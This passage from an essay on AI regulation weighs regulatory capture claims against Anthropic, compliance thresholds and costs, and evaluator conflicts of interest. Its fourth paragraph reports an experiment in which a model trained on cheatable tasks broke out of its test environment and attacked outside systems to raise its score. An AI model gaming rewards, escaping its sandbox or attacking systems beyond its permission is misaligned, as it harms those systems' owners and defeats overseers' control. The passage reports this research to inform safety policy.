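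Critics accuse Anthropic of a subtler version of this. The White House adviser David Sacks said in October 2025 that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is an industry's control of the regulation meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire their own regulation, which serves mainly to benefit them. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replies that Anthropic's leaders are not faking their concern. He may well be right, but a company can sincerely want a rule that also hurts its competitors.

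The American Conservative makes the more specific complaint that Amodei's proposals would strangle new companies, because only rich ones could afford to comply. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this by exempting small start-ups. Its rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either have over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

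Complying would still be harder for a company just over the line than for the largest ones. Suppose the required tests cost $20 million a year. That is 4 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.04 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might support the rule for that reason alone. Yet a smaller developer's model could also start an epidemic, so exempting it to keep competition fair would put everyone at risk. A government could avoid choosing between fair competition and safety by paying for the tests itself, or by charging developers in proportion to their revenue.

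The best argument for companies' involvement is that regulators need to know what the companies know. For example, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to get a better score, and it did so more often than models without that training. This finding is useful for writing safety laws because it suggests inspecting the training tasks as well as the finished model. An official with no access to such a company could hardly have run the experiment.

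But a company can supply this kind of knowledge as evidence without writing the rule, and others can then question it, as they would in court. Developers' submissions would be easier to question if legislatures published them and other people could examine the systems they describe. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems once they had access, so outsiders can supply some of the necessary knowledge. Companies' own knowledge also has gaps. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not warn it how badly its models might behave.

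A developer that pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had before 2008. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. It also points to funding and family ties between Anthropic and METR, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The evaluators may do honest work, but they would have less reason to please the company if a public body chose them and paid them from a fee on all developers.
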